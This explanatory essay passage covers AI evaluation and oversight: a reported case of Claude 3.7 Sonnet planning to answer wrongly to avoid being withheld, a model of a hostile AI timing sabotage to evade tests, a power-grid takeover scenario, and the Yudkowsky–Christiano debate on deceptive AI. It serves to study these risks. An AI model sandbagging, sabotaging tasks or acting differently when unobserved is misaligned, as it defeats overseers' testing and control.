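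AI models can already recognise some tests. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read that a high score in biology would prevent its release, and it planned to get some answers wrong. It then reasoned that this was probably a test of its honesty and answered correctly. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have learned little about what the model would do if it thought nobody was checking.

Testing works much better if the AI can't tell tests from real use. In the model by Kovařík and colleagues, a hostile AI that gains nothing from good behaviour in real use then does best by sabotaging about one task in 1,000. It has a 37 per cent chance of passing the tests, and if it passes, it plants about ten flaws in the 10,000 real tasks. Even when the tests miss it, they limit the damage, because the risk of being caught keeps it from sabotaging more often.

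This protection can disappear if the AI can sometimes tell that a task is real. Suppose 1 per cent of real tasks contain something that could never appear in a test. The AI could sabotage about 100 of the 10,000 tasks while behaving perfectly on the rest and in every test, so running more tests wouldn't expose it. Developers can respond by making the tests more realistic or by restricting real use until it resembles the tests.

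Utah's acne app comes close to that restriction. It receives the same kind of questionnaire and face scans at every stage, and it chooses from the same short list of treatments. Nothing suggests that it has any reason to behave differently once the physicians check less often. An AI with wider powers would be harder to test this way. If it were waiting for a chance to take over a power grid, it would behave well in any trial that didn't offer one, and overseers couldn't offer a real chance without risking a takeover.

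### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks this makes advanced AI different from nearly every other engineering problem. Engineers usually learn from failures and try again. But the first time people operate an AI able to kill everyone, they have to get it right, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. He calls this the first critical try. He doesn't think the problem is impossible in principle, and he says people would probably solve it within a century if they had unlimited attempts.

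He accepts that people can learn from weaker systems first, but he worries that the lessons may not carry over, because some problems appear only in more capable AI, such as behaving well in order to deceive developers. With no other information about the order in which problems will appear, someone might guess that this one comes about halfway. In that case, about half of the problems will first appear naturally when an AI can already hide them. Researchers could try to produce those problems early, in systems too weak to be dangerous, but they would have to think of them first.

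Christiano agrees that people must get the first critical try right. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he objects that Yudkowsky often slides from this to the much stronger claim that people can't learn from experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can build small models of the failures they fear and see which remedies work. They can also study deceptive AI in advance. If they solve that problem, they can go on to study the later ones, which they may otherwise never see.

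Christiano also expects a smaller gap between the safe attempts and the dangerous one. Developers will probably keep training AI systems as their abilities gradually increase, instead of training a weak system and hoping it still behaves well after a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides what it can do until it is ready to act. Christiano replies that training rewards impressive work and so selects against systems that hold back. People should therefore see slightly weaker versions of a dangerous ability before the dangerous version arrives.

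The disagreement is mostly about how much people can infer from safe attempts, and nuclear physics has examples on both sides. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. They measured the neutrons as the pile grew and predicted which layer would make a chain reaction possible. Nobody had crossed that threshold before, but they had a theory they could use to predict what would happen above it from measurements below it. The designers of the bomb at Bikini Atoll also had a theory, as well as experience with earlier bombs. But the explosion was 2.5 times as large as they predicted, because they thought one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

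AI researchers have no theory as good as Fermi's for predicting how a system will behave when it becomes more capable. Christiano seems right that experiments on weaker systems can reveal a great deal, but Yudkowsky also seems right that the critical attempt could still be unsafe even if those experiments all go well. How much they still disagree depends mainly on whether AI develops as gradually as Christiano expects.

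Christiano also worries that developers can probably build valuable products without making AI reliably safe, so their failures won't force them to solve the problem before the critical attempt. He thinks this makes the science only moderately harder but makes the problem vastly harder for institutions. In Utah, a state office can hold back an acne app until it meets its targets, but a company racing to build the most capable AI may have no such office overseeing it. Each successful trial also gives the company another reason to go faster.
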